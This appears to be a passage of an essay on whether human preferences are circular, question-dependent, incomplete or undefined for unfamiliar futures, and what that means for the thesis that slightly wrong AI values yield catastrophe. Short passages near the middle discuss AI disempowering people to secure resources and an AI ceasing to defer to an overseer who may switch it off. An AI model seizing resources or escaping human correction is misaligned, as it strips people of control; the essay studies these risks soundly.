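In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) tried to produce circular preferences by asking Harvard students to choose between gambles from a set of five. Gamble *a* gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble had a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, up to *e*, which gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The students saw each chance as the black part of a disc, without any figures. Tversky expected some of them to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between *a* and *e* and take the better chance. Anyone who did this would prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d*, *d* to *e*, and *e* to *a*.

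Tversky gave 18 students a short test, picked out the eight whose choices seemed intransitive, and had them make every comparison 20 times over five weeks. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but also chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Six of the eight had a circle in their majority choices, and Tversky counted five of these as statistically significant. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

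But people also change their minds, which can make their preferences look circular. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who meets her student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest to where she is teaching that day. Her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. So she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although she has a consistent ranking on each day.

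There is a way to tell the two apart. Let $P(x,y)$ be how often a person chooses $x$ over $y$. If she has some consistent ranking whenever she chooses, even if it isn't always the same one, then for any three options

$$P(x,y) + P(y,z) - P(x,z) \leq 1.$$

If someone's rankings are consistent at every moment, she must prefer $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ at the same moment at least $P(x,y) + P(y,z) - 1$ of the time, and at those moments she must also prefer $x$ to $z$. So $P(x,y) + P(y,z) - P(x,z)$ can't be more than 1. The academic is exactly at this limit, since $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$. Tversky's student chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time, *c* over *e* 60% and *a* over *e* 15%, which gives 1.15. But 20 choices per pair is a small sample, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that someone with consistent rankings would do at least this badly by chance about a third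 of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students failed by a statistically significant margin.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they hadn't screened, using Tversky's gambles at modern prices and two new sets of gambles. One student failed the test significantly on two of the three sets, and nobody else failed it on any, which is about what chance would produce. They concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences. *Risky decision making*, a paper on whether people form circular preferences by ignoring small differences, criticizes the older studies on similar grounds and adds that simple response errors could explain some of the data.

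More recent work is less favourable to the sceptics. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in total. They found strong evidence for a model that produces circles in majority choices for about 35% of participants. For about 23%, they found strong evidence for a model that also breaks the inequality above, which changes of mind can't explain. The true shares may be higher, because the 116 include 26 people whom Tversky and another researcher had screened out and whose choices couldn't be reanalysed. The results also vary a lot between studies. In the most recent replication, by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober (2014), eight of the 29 participants were in the second group, compared with one of the 18 in Regenwetter's.

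Ranyard and colleagues could also predict who would have circular preferences. Of the 29 people whose earlier choices suggested a circle, 20 went on to show one, compared with 5 of the other 31. Random slips wouldn't be predictable in this way, but a stable habit of switching between several consistent rankings would be.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used a different kind of lottery. Suppose A is equally likely to pay £2, £4 or £9, B to pay £1, £6 or £8, and C to pay £3, £5 or £7. All three pay £5 on average, but A has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and C has the same chance of paying more than A. So anyone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna designed lotteries around this paradox and found that such a cycle could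 be the most common pattern of preferences, even after they had considered whether consistent but changeable preferences could explain it.

Some people probably have truly circular preferences over some options. But these researchers chose options they expected to produce circles, so we can't infer from the percentages how common circles are in ordinary life.

### When the answer depends on the question

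A second kind of inconsistency is easier to reproduce. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about two bets with almost the same average payoff. One gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The researchers first asked participants which bet they would rather play, and about an hour later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

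They analysed six such pairs for 173 students. Of these students, 127 later asked for more money for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Careless mistakes wouldn't lean so heavily in one direction. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because students who made them had rated the strength of their original preference at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong).

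The effect was weaker but persisted when 14 students played for real money. They made each choice three times and were reminded of their earlier answers. When they chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one 11% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

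Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes two things the reversals might mean. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $5. If both prices are accurate, her preferences are circular: she is indifferent between the riskier bet and $5, prefers $5 to $4, is indifferent between $4 and the safer bet, and prefers the safer bet to the riskier one. Alternatively, her preferences may depend on whether she is asked to choose or to set a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured this second explanation. They thought that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it downwards, but do nothing similar when they choose. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the riskier bet's prize affected prices but not choices, and the size of its losses affected choices but not prices.

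Preferences that depend on how the question is asked are more awkward for talk of "human values" than circular preferences are. Someone with circular preferences at least has a definite preference between any two options, while someone whose preferences depend on the question might not. An AI that learned her values from her choices would reach different conclusions from one that learned them from the prices she puts on the options.

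But all of these experiments used choices between options of similar value. Tversky's best gamble was worth $1.83 on average and his worst $1.46, and when he roughly doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, the number of students with the circular pattern fell from 13 out of 36 to 6. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the average value of the bets in each pair. Small gambles are weak evidence about how anyone would rank whole futures, but these results suggest that inconsistencies are most common when the options are about equally attractive. People can recognise a catastrophe without having consistent preferences between such options.

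### Disasters below the circle

Suppose a woman judges futures the way Tversky's students judged gambles. Future A contains 10 billion people with superb lives. B contains 15 billion people whose lives are slightly worse, and C contains 20 billion whose lives are slightly worse than those in B. When two populations are fairly close in size, she chooses the one with better lives, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But C has twice as many people as A, a difference that seems to her too big to ignore, so she prefers C to A. She also prefers all three to a universe full of paperclips.

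Like the man looking for a flat, she has preferences that no utility function can represent, but paperclips are still worse than all the alternatives. A, B and C are her **top cycle**, the smallest group of options where she prefers each one to every option outside the group. For her, we can restate the fragility of value as the claim that strongly optimising for slightly wrong values yields an outcome worse than every option in the top cycle.

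To find out whether the paperclips are nearly worthless to her, and not just worse than everything in the cycle, we can ask her about gambles. Suppose she would swap the paperclips for a 1% chance of A and a 99% chance of an empty universe, and would do the same for B or C. Then the paperclips are worth less than a hundredth of any future in her top cycle, if an empty universe counts as zero. She needs clear preferences about these few gambles, but her preferences as a whole don't have to be complete or consistent.

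If an AI left out consciousness, as in one of Yudkowsky's examples, the result would probably fall below her top cycle, since A, B and C all contain people with good lives. But if the AI's only mistake is valuing large populations a little more than she does, it might choose C. She could object that she prefers B, but she could object to any choice in the same way, so the mistake has not deprived her of anything a perfect assistant could have preserved.

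A perfect assistant could even reach any of the three by asking her to choose between two at a time. If it offers her A or B and then offers her choice against C, she ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if it starts with A and C, she ends up with B. Which future she gets depends on the order of the questions, but she doesn't end up with paperclips in any order.

Some of the fragility results work the same way. Neth's condition of Actual Balance involves only direct comparisons with the present state, so it doesn't matter if the person's preferences among other states are cyclic.

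The restated thesis has a weakness, which is that a circle might be large enough to include something dreadful. Eckersley describes a result by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about four principles that many people find compelling. Here it is with illustrative numbers for how well people's lives go, where anything above zero is worth living:

| Future | Population | How well their lives go |
|---|---|---|
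| Paradise | 1 billion | 90 |
| Mixture | The same 1 billion, plus 1 trillion others | 91 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| Crowd | 1.001 trillion | 2 |
| Happier crowd | 1.001 trillion | 3 |

1. Mixture is at least as good as Paradise. It makes everyone in Paradise better off and adds lives that are worth living.
2. Crowd is at least as good as Mixture. It has the same number of people and no inequality, and the trillion people at the bottom are better off. (The principle requires only that this holds when the group at the bottom is large enough. Suppose a trillion is enough.)
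3. Happier crowd is better than Crowd, because everyone is better off.
4. Paradise is at least as good as Happier crowd, because some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Someone who accepts all four principles has preferences that run in a circle, from Paradise to a trillion drab lives and back. If this is her top cycle, then under the restated thesis an AI that fills the universe with drab lives hasn't produced a disaster, even though she thinks Paradise is at least as good. She might drop one of the principles on reflection, but until she does, her inconsistency makes the thesis weaker. It still applies to a universe full of paperclips and to one with nobody in it.

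### Optimising a contradiction

Someone could object that it makes no sense to optimise contradictory values. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she ranks none of them best, so there is no ideal future for the AI to miss. Carlsmith briefly raises the worry that it may be unclear what optimising such values very hard, or at all, means.

The reply is that only the AI's values have to be definite enough to optimise. Human values just have to be good enough to judge the result, and the woman with the circle can do that.

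This reply doesn't address what it means for the AI's values to be *slightly* wrong, which is less clear if no consistent set of values is exactly right. One option is to count the pairs of futures on which the AI and the woman disagree. Any consistent AI must disagree with her about at least one pair in her circle. Suppose that there are 1,000 futures, that the paperclip universe is the worst of them, and that A, B and C form her only circle. An AI that ranks A above B above C, and otherwise copies her, disagrees with her about one pair out of 499,500, and brings about A. If we then move the paperclip universe from the bottom of the AI's ranking to the top, it disagrees with her about 1,000 pairs. It still agrees with her about 99.8% of all pairs, but it fills the universe with paperclips.

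So a near miss can be ruinous even when the person has no utility function. This closely resembles Cross and colleagues' result about finite worlds, in which disagreement about a single state could be enough for catastrophe. The example also shows that the mistake a user's inconsistency forces on an AI can be harmless, while another mistake that looks just as minor is fatal.

An AI trained on inconsistent human judgements might end up with circular values. The objection would then apply to the AI, and it would be unclear what it means for the AI to optimise its values to an extreme. The AI might be erratic as a result, but that is no reason to expect it to be harmless.

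### Complexity without consistency

The complexity of value doesn't depend on consistency. A set of preferences can contradict itself and still have no short description.

In one respect, consistency makes preferences simpler. Five gambles form ten pairs, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of preference, but only 120 of them are consistent rankings. Specifying any one of the patterns takes 10 bits, while specifying a consistent ranking takes about 7. The difference grows with more options, because the number of pairs increases much faster than the length of a ranking.

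Inconsistent preferences need not be complicated. Tversky suspected his students of using a simple rule, taking the better chance if the difference was large enough to matter and otherwise taking the bigger prize. The complexity of human values depends on how many separate things people care about and how these interact, which someone could work out without first deciding whether people are consistent. Frankena's list of goods, for example, would be just as long even if nobody could say how to weigh one against another.

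### Gaps in a person's preferences

The woman who couldn't choose between a nursing job and an orchestra had a gap in her preferences. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that people can still compare such options. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to be the more creative artist, and they don't seem exactly equal either, since a slightly more creative Mozart wouldn't clearly beat Michelangelo. But Mozart is clearly more creative than an artist with no talent, and a series of artists, each slightly less creative than the one before, could lead from Michelangelo down to that artist. Chang finds it implausible that one small step in the series could make the difference between an artist we can compare with Mozart and one we can't. She concludes that we can compare Mozart and Michelangelo too, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse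 and equal, which she calls parity.

Other philosophers think such pairs are incomparable, or that it is vague which is better. All sides can accept that Mozart is better than the artist with no talent, which is the part of the example that matters for fragility. Someone who can't say whether deep friendship matters more than great discoveries can still prefer a world with either to a world with neither.

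Gaps in a person's preferences are hard to find in experiments because most experiments don't let participants report them. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that Tversky's students had to pick one gamble from every pair and couldn't say that they were indifferent or had no preference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an observer, since she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. Some of the inconsistency in the data might therefore come from gaps in people's preferences.

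Economists have worked out how to represent preferences that have gaps. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility function can respect all the preferences such a person does have. But it also ranks the pairs she leaves unranked, so we can't recover her gaps from it. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this by using a set of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$. If her preferences over gambles are transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition, there is a set such that

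$$p \succeq q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

She thinks gamble $p$ is at least as good as $q$ exactly when every function ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$. If some functions rank $p$ higher and others rank $q$ higher, she has no preference between $p$ and $q$. Each function gives an **admissible ranking**, a complete and consistent ranking that is compatible with all the preferences she has.

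### Fragility on every admissible ranking

For someone with incomplete preferences, fragility means that strongly optimising for slightly wrong values yields an outcome that is nearly worthless on *every* ranking those preferences allow. Suppose a man's preferences allow two rankings, one that gives more weight to friendship and one that gives more weight to discovery. On each, a universe with nobody in it scores 0 and the best possible future scores 1.

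| Outcome | Friendship ranking | Discovery ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: loving communities that learn little | 1 | 0.1 |
| *b*: brilliant scientists who rarely meet | 0.1 | 1 |
| *c*: some of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *d*: nobody conscious | 0 | 0 |

He prefers *a*, *b* and *c* to *d*, and has no preference among the first three. If an AI brings about *d*, the result is determinately a disaster, because it is one on both rankings. If it brings about *a*, the result is perfect on one ranking and 90% worse than it could have been on the other, so it's indeterminate whether the result is a disaster.

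If *c* is feasible, an AI could aim for it and get a fairly good outcome on both rankings. Otherwise, even an AI that understood him perfectly would have to choose something nearly worthless on one of them. The AI might avoid this if value grows in proportion to resources, because using half the galaxies for *a* and half for *b* would score $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$ on both rankings, almost as much as *c*.

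How worried he should be about *a* depends on why his preferences have a gap. If there is a fact about whether friendship or discovery matters more, and he doesn't know it, then *a* might have lost nine-tenths of what was possible. If there is no such fact, *b* would not have been better. On that view, incompleteness weakens the fragility thesis, since an AI with either ranking would bring about an outcome he has no decisive reason to regret.

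But the fragility thesis also makes gaps a more serious problem. If intense optimisation for slightly different values usually leads to worthless outcomes, the same should be true of his own admissible rankings, which may differ only slightly from each other. The best future on one would usually be nearly worthless on another, so he could not safely give an optimiser any precise version of his values. Anyone who thinks that value is very fragile should therefore expect compromises like *c* to be rare or hard to reach. The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee from the last section gives the opposite result in a favourable case. If any two of his rankings differ by at most 0.05 on every outcome, the best future on one is within 0.1 of the best on each of the others.

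Gaps in preferences can also make it indeterminate whether an AI's values are a near miss. In the railway example, the people in charge thought it worse to delay train 1 than train 2. Suppose instead that they can't say which delay is worse, so that a second ranking with those two values swapped is also admissible. The agent that overvalued the crash disagrees with the first ranking about one state out of four, but with the second about three. It is therefore indeterminate whether the agent was nearly right, but it caused a disaster on either ranking, because both give the crash a value of 0.

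The same method extends Cross and colleagues' theorem about continuous worlds. If all of a person's admissible rankings share a worst state, we can build the spiked proxy from any one of them, with the spike at that state. This proxy passes a check against that ranking, but under enough optimisation it is catastrophic according to all of them. The method requires a shared worst state, so it wouldn't work for someone who couldn't say whether a universe of endless identical bliss was close to the best possible future or the worst.

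### Should an AI's values have gaps too?

Eckersley thinks designers should stop trying to give powerful AI systems one complete set of values. His argument starts from theorems like Arrhenius's. Any objective function that ranks all possible populations must break one of the four principles, so a system that maximises it will sometimes do things most of us find clearly wrong. Eckersley applies this to present-day systems as well as future ones, and gives the example of software that helps divide doctors' time and laboratory tests among patients.

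He considers several solutions. Designers could set an exchange rate between, for example, total and average wellbeing, but he thinks a fixed rate makes no sense, because a change in population size could make either total or average wellbeing count for almost nothing. They could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but he thinks that would be irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which to accept. They could also have the AI learn its objective from people. He replies that people's comparisons of options will contain the same conflicts, and that an AI that learns a complete ranking will still have to violate one of the principles.

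His own proposal is to make the AI's objective uncertain. One version leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, and he proves that leaving a single pair unranked is never enough to escape a circle. Suppose we try to save Arrhenius's principles by leaving Paradise and Happier crowd unranked. The other three steps still imply that Happier crowd is better than Crowd, which is at least as good as Mixture, which is at least as good as Paradise. It follows that Happier crowd is better than Paradise, so the pair is ranked after all. We have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, for example by leaving Paradise unranked against both Mixture and Happier crowd.

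The other version gives the AI a probability for each possible ranking. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 100%, and at least one is 25% or higher. For a circle with $n$ steps, at least one is $1/n$ or higher.

Eckersley suggests that an AI that can't rank two options could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a clearly better alternative, among other things, but he admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that almost any powerful agent whose objective is certain and open-ended will try to disempower others, because they might get in its way. An agent with an uncertain objective, he conjectures, won't do this unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives.

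He proves neither conjecture, and there is a reason to doubt the second. Energy, materials and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so an AI that is unsure which of a hundred objectives is right might conclude that controlling the world's resources would help with all of them. Gaps in preferences would restrain it only where its possible objectives call for different actions.

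This also limits what Eckersley's proposal could do about fragility. An AI with both of the man's rankings might well choose *c*, which would be better than *a* or *b*. But if all the AI's rankings leave out the importance of consciousness, it will see nothing wrong with *d*, however uncertain it is about everything else. Having many rankings helps only if they include the right ones, or something close enough to them.

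Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar recommendation through a model in which an AI can act, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. The AI doesn't know the human's utility function and learns about it from her preferences. They prove that the AI will always remain under her supervision if she is fully rational. If she is only partly rational, this is guaranteed only if the AI keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants. They then apply this to people whose preferences have gaps. A common way to train chatbots is to show people two answers and ask which is better, without letting them reply that they can't compare the two. An AI trained on those choices would treat the gaps in a person's preferences as mistakes, and the more mistakes it attributes to her, the less reason it has to defer to her. It would also learn an exact exchange rate between things she had never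 been able to compare.

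## When values are undefined for unfamiliar futures

The man who couldn't choose between friendship and discovery understood both options. But the best future according to some precise value function might be one that nobody has imagined, full of minds and experiences we have no words for. People may have no view about such a future, and perhaps nothing about them determines what their view should be.

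This is a problem for the fragility thesis because the thesis is a claim about how good or bad extreme futures would be, and people have no practice judging such futures.

### Why there might be no fact

The worry goes like this:

1. People formed their values on ordinary cases.
2. A future that scores as high as possible on some value function is unlikely to resemble those cases.
3. Many value functions agree about ordinary cases and disagree about extreme ones, and nothing about people makes one of these functions the right one.
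4. So there may be no fact about how good the highest-scoring future is.

The sense of taste shows how values come to fit ordinary cases. Heylighen explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that an animal can't rely on natural selection to learn which berries are poisonous, because eating them would kill it. Animals evolved an internal substitute instead. Bitter berries taste bad, so the animal spits them out. This works for the berries its ancestors encountered, but it wouldn't protect the animal from a new poison that tasted of strawberries.

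In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) argues that principles built from our moral intuitions needn't give useful or even consistent answers to new problems. On his account, morality evolved to help our ancestors coordinate by giving them intuitive reactions to certain kinds of event, under pressures that sometimes conflicted. Today's dilemmas often involve far larger numbers or much starker trade-offs than our ancestors faced.

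The second premise is hard to deny if the AI optimises hard enough, and extremal Goodhart relies on it too.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is stronger than the claim that the right function is hard to find. Heylighen argues that nobody could specify a complete utility function for the real world, because the number of possible outcomes explodes when many variables interact. That is a limit on computation. Nobody can compute the best opening move in chess either, but there is a fact about which moves would win, lose or draw against perfect play. The worry here is that human values don't determine an answer for some unfamiliar futures, so there is no such fact to find.

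### Concepts that come apart

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander uses happiness to show how rules might stop giving clear answers. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are. Still, we all agree that a millionaire who spends his days hiking and playing with his children is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, so these differences don't show that happiness is an empty idea.

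Alexander's explanation is that we learn the word from clear cases like these. A child hears that the millionaire must be happy and the prisoner must be sad. She can't learn from these examples whether happiness is satisfaction with life or good feelings, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. If you later ask her whether a satisfied but unemotional Finn is happier than a cheerful but dissatisfied Costa Rican, her answer will probably come from an accident in how she learned the word. Another child could learn from the same examples and give the opposite answer. They might agree about 99.9% of cases and never find out that they mean slightly different things.

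Alexander points out that splitting the difference between satisfaction and good feelings would settle the matter only if we could measure both objectively and knew that they were equally important.

He thinks moral theories are in the same position, and compares them to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Moral theories similarly agree in everyday life, but diverge widely on what to do with the universe once people can do anything.

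The disagreement over ideal futures is worse than a weakening correlation. The person with the strongest arm doesn't usually have the strongest grip, but his grip is still very strong. By contrast, Alexander says that a universe converted into blissful nerve tissue would be an abomination from a religious point of view, not the second-best outcome. If he is right, the fragility thesis gets some support, because two value systems that agreed about everything in ordinary life can regard each other's ideal futures as terrible.

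But Alexander finds the same conflict within himself. His moral sense tells him to follow all the lines at once, and when they divide, each destination repels him because it is so far from the others. It is unclear what the fragility thesis could mean for him, since he can recognise several extreme futures as bad but can't identify the ideal one that a slightly wrong AI would miss.

He adds that this is a problem only for people who think morality depends on our conception of it. Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks can say that one of the lines is the right one. The thesis would then be about how far the AI's values are from the moral truth, and confusion in human judgement would only make that truth harder to find.

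### Theories that can't be completed

Ngo doubts that a moral theory can fill in what our intuitions leave out. He uses "moral indefinability" for the claim that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to all moral dilemmas while also being as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as we would like. He expects we may have to put up with a theory that gives no answer to some important questions, that endorses a vague claim but rejects every way of making it precise, or that switches principles when the number of lives at stake passes some arbitrary threshold.

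In one of Ngo's examples, killing children is terrible but not having children is fine, even when the two lead to roughly the same outcome. Yet human extinction seems terrible whether it happens because people die or because nobody is born. It is hard to find one principle that explains all of these judgements, and Ngo suspects that any principle we settle on will require giving up some of them.

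He also argues that many of our concepts have no sharp boundaries. Nobody can define "table" in a way that cleanly separates tables from desks, benches and large flat rocks on stilts, and he thinks it implausible that we will ever find precise criteria for contentment or boredom. The mind in Yudkowsky's example, which replays one experience forever, has clearly lost boredom. But if a civilisation repeats each experience once every ten thousand years, there may be no fact about whether it has kept boredom.

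Ngo doubts that any set of values is precisely right, but he accepts something close to the fragility thesis. He considers a strict hedonic utilitarian, who cares only about maximising happiness. This person would kill everyone who wasn't maximally happy if he could replace them with people who were. Given any precise definition of welfare, he would look for edge cases that push it to extreme values. To Ngo, thinking about this person feels remarkably like thinking about an unsafe AI. Ngo's own solution is to move towards "lots of good things" without moving as far as possible in that direction. If he is right, every exact value function is slightly wrong, so we can expect trouble from an extreme optimiser without knowing the right values.

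### Why watching people doesn't settle it

An AI can't find the missing facts from people's behaviour alone, even with unlimited data, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. This result applies to inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for working out what someone wants from her behaviour.

Behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how she turns her wants into actions, biases and mistakes included. Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns wants into actions a planner. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and produces a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation. So $p(R) = \pi$, and the AI can observe only $\pi$. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from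 that reward function. They prove this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee, the train over the car, and chips over salad. Here are four explanations, with a score for each option. The first three use Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions.

| Explanation | Tea / coffee | Train / car | Chips / salad | What an AI serving her values would give her |
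|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks whatever she likes most | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Tea, the train, chips |
| She picks whatever she likes least | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Coffee, the car, salad |
| She likes everything equally and acts from habit | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything |
| She picks what she likes most, but can't resist chips | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Tea, the train, salad |

All four explanations fit her choices perfectly, although the first two give her exactly opposite values. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem assumes that the AI already knows what she would do in every situation.

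Scientists often deal with an excess of theories by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or program length, and find that this doesn't help either. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so you can turn any explanation into its opposite by adding two minus signs, which takes hardly any extra code. The explanations in the first three rows are also among the simplest possible, because it takes only a few steps to construct them from the policy.

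The explanation a friend would give is probably more complicated, because it has to include her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes would have to include facts like these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the friend's explanation is more complicated, but they don't prove it. Their whole result also depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the friend's explanation was the shortest.

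The losses could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that if an AI knows nothing about the reward function, whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions are good enough for everyday choices about food and drink, but they are less uniform than they look. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Such assumptions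 are unlikely to settle whether someone who prefers a universe of uniform bliss has seen something important or made a terrible mistake.

The theorem leaves open whether facts about the brain could determine what people value where behaviour can't, so it doesn't show that people have no definite values. But we would still have to decide which brain processes count as wants and which as errors, and we couldn't determine that from a brain scan alone.

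### Values on reflection

The usual response is to appeal to the values a person would have on reflection. This works well for simple mistakes. If a man votes to drain a marsh without knowing that a village gets its water from it, better information would change his vote without changing his values. But for unfamiliar futures, reflection has to produce values where there weren't any.

Critics of this repair point out that people don't have a written goal, as a machine might have in its memory. We could make such a machine cleverer and better informed, then read its memory to check that it still had the same goal. If people's values are by definition whatever reflection produces, we have nothing to check the result against, so a lot depends on which process of reflection we pick.

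Different processes of reflection seem to give different results. Suppose a man cares about both wild places and the suffering of animals. He spends a year with ecologists, then reads about how many young animals starve or get eaten, and comes to see those deaths as part of something magnificent. If he had read about the deaths first, he might have noticed little else during his year with the ecologists and concluded that nature is a catastrophe. Both versions of him would have the same information, but they would want very different things done with a planet full of animals, and each would think the other had gone wrong.

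The woman with circular preferences is in the same position, because the future she ranked first after making her preferences consistent could depend on the order in which she examined them.

You might try to avoid this by giving people all the relevant facts at once. No human brain could hold them, so the idealised person would have to be very different from the original. Suppose the idealised version told the original person to convert the planet into something he has no concept for, and assured him that he would agree if he understood. He would have to decide whether it had seen something he couldn't or had gone wrong.

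To make that decision, he needs some way to tell insight from brainwashing. He could use his present attitudes as the standard, but they may be as incomplete and inconsistent as the values he is trying to repair. If he uses the attitudes he would have after reflecting, he must already know which kind of reflection counts. He could also use a standard that doesn't depend on his attitudes, such as full information, but it is hard to say why that standard should have authority over him if he doesn't accept it. Ngo adds that an idealised self might be convinced by the arguments for moral indefinability, in which case reflection wouldn't give a definite answer either.

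These objections don't show that everything depends on the route. The man might come to oppose pointless cruelty on every route he would be willing to trust. We could say that a question is settled on reflection if all such routes lead to the same answer, and treat the remaining questions as gaps, much as we did with admissible rankings. This gives up the idea that reflection produces one utility function, but keeps the answers on which the routes agree.

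### People and machines that iron out their tensions

Pessimists about AI often treat machine reflection as a source of danger. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who predicts that the first AI minds will be a messy pile of parts with no clearly separate goal. Soares thinks their eventual behaviour will be sensitive to how each mind "irons out the tensions within itself over time". Yudkowsky explains that this might go badly because failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects a utility function, and a reflecting mind could settle on any of many consistent utility functions.

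Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to people. Human minds are also messy collections of parts, and how they resolve their internal tensions also depends on small details. If reflection can shift a fairly nice AI's values in an arbitrary direction, it's unclear why it wouldn't do the same to a fairly nice human's.

One answer is that people start with better values. A human who reflects badly will probably still want there to be conscious beings who enjoy their lives, and Carlsmith himself thinks many people would create something much better than a universe of paperclips if they were in control. But this answer depends on how far an AI's starting values are from ours, and an AI that has learned from a great deal of human writing might start fairly close to us. It doesn't show that human reflection is more reliable than a machine's.

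Another answer is that a person can't go wrong by reflecting, because her values are defined as whatever she ends up with, whereas an AI's reflection can go wrong by her standards. This makes human reflection safe only by definition. If she could have ended up with several incompatible sets of values, one of her possible selves might find another's favourite future about as worthless as we would find a universe full of paperclips.

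Whether that would happen depends on whether reflection leads slightly different people, or the same person on different days, to different values, and on whether value is fragile. These two conditions are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other.

| | Fragility is true | Fragility is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar starting points lead to the same values** | Similar people would choose the same future. An AI that ended up with slightly different values would ruin it. | Similar people would choose the same future. An AI that ended up with slightly different values would do almost as well. |
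| **Similar starting points lead to different values** | A person's ideal future could be nearly worthless to someone very like her, or to the person she would have become by thinking in a different order. | Similar people would choose different futures, but each would be happy with the other's. |

The cases of the marsh voter and the man with the ecologists show how you might decide between the rows, but not which column we are in. An argument for fragility that relies on the unpredictability of reflection establishes only half of what it needs to.

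### Goodhart's law without a target

If neither behaviour nor reflection determines a single set of values, it's hard to say what Goodhart's law means for human values, since there may be no real target for a proxy to diverge from. Charlie Steiner, who wrote a series of posts about this problem, argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* (2021) that we should stop looking for such a target.

Steiner thinks the problem looks hopeless on the usual picture, in which our true values are a nearly infinitely small target and missing it is bad. But people are physical systems, and saying what a physical system wants requires choosing a way to model it. Even complete knowledge of someone's brain would leave room for different models. Steiner treats several of these models as potentially acceptable descriptions of the same person, rather than as competing guesses about a hidden truth.

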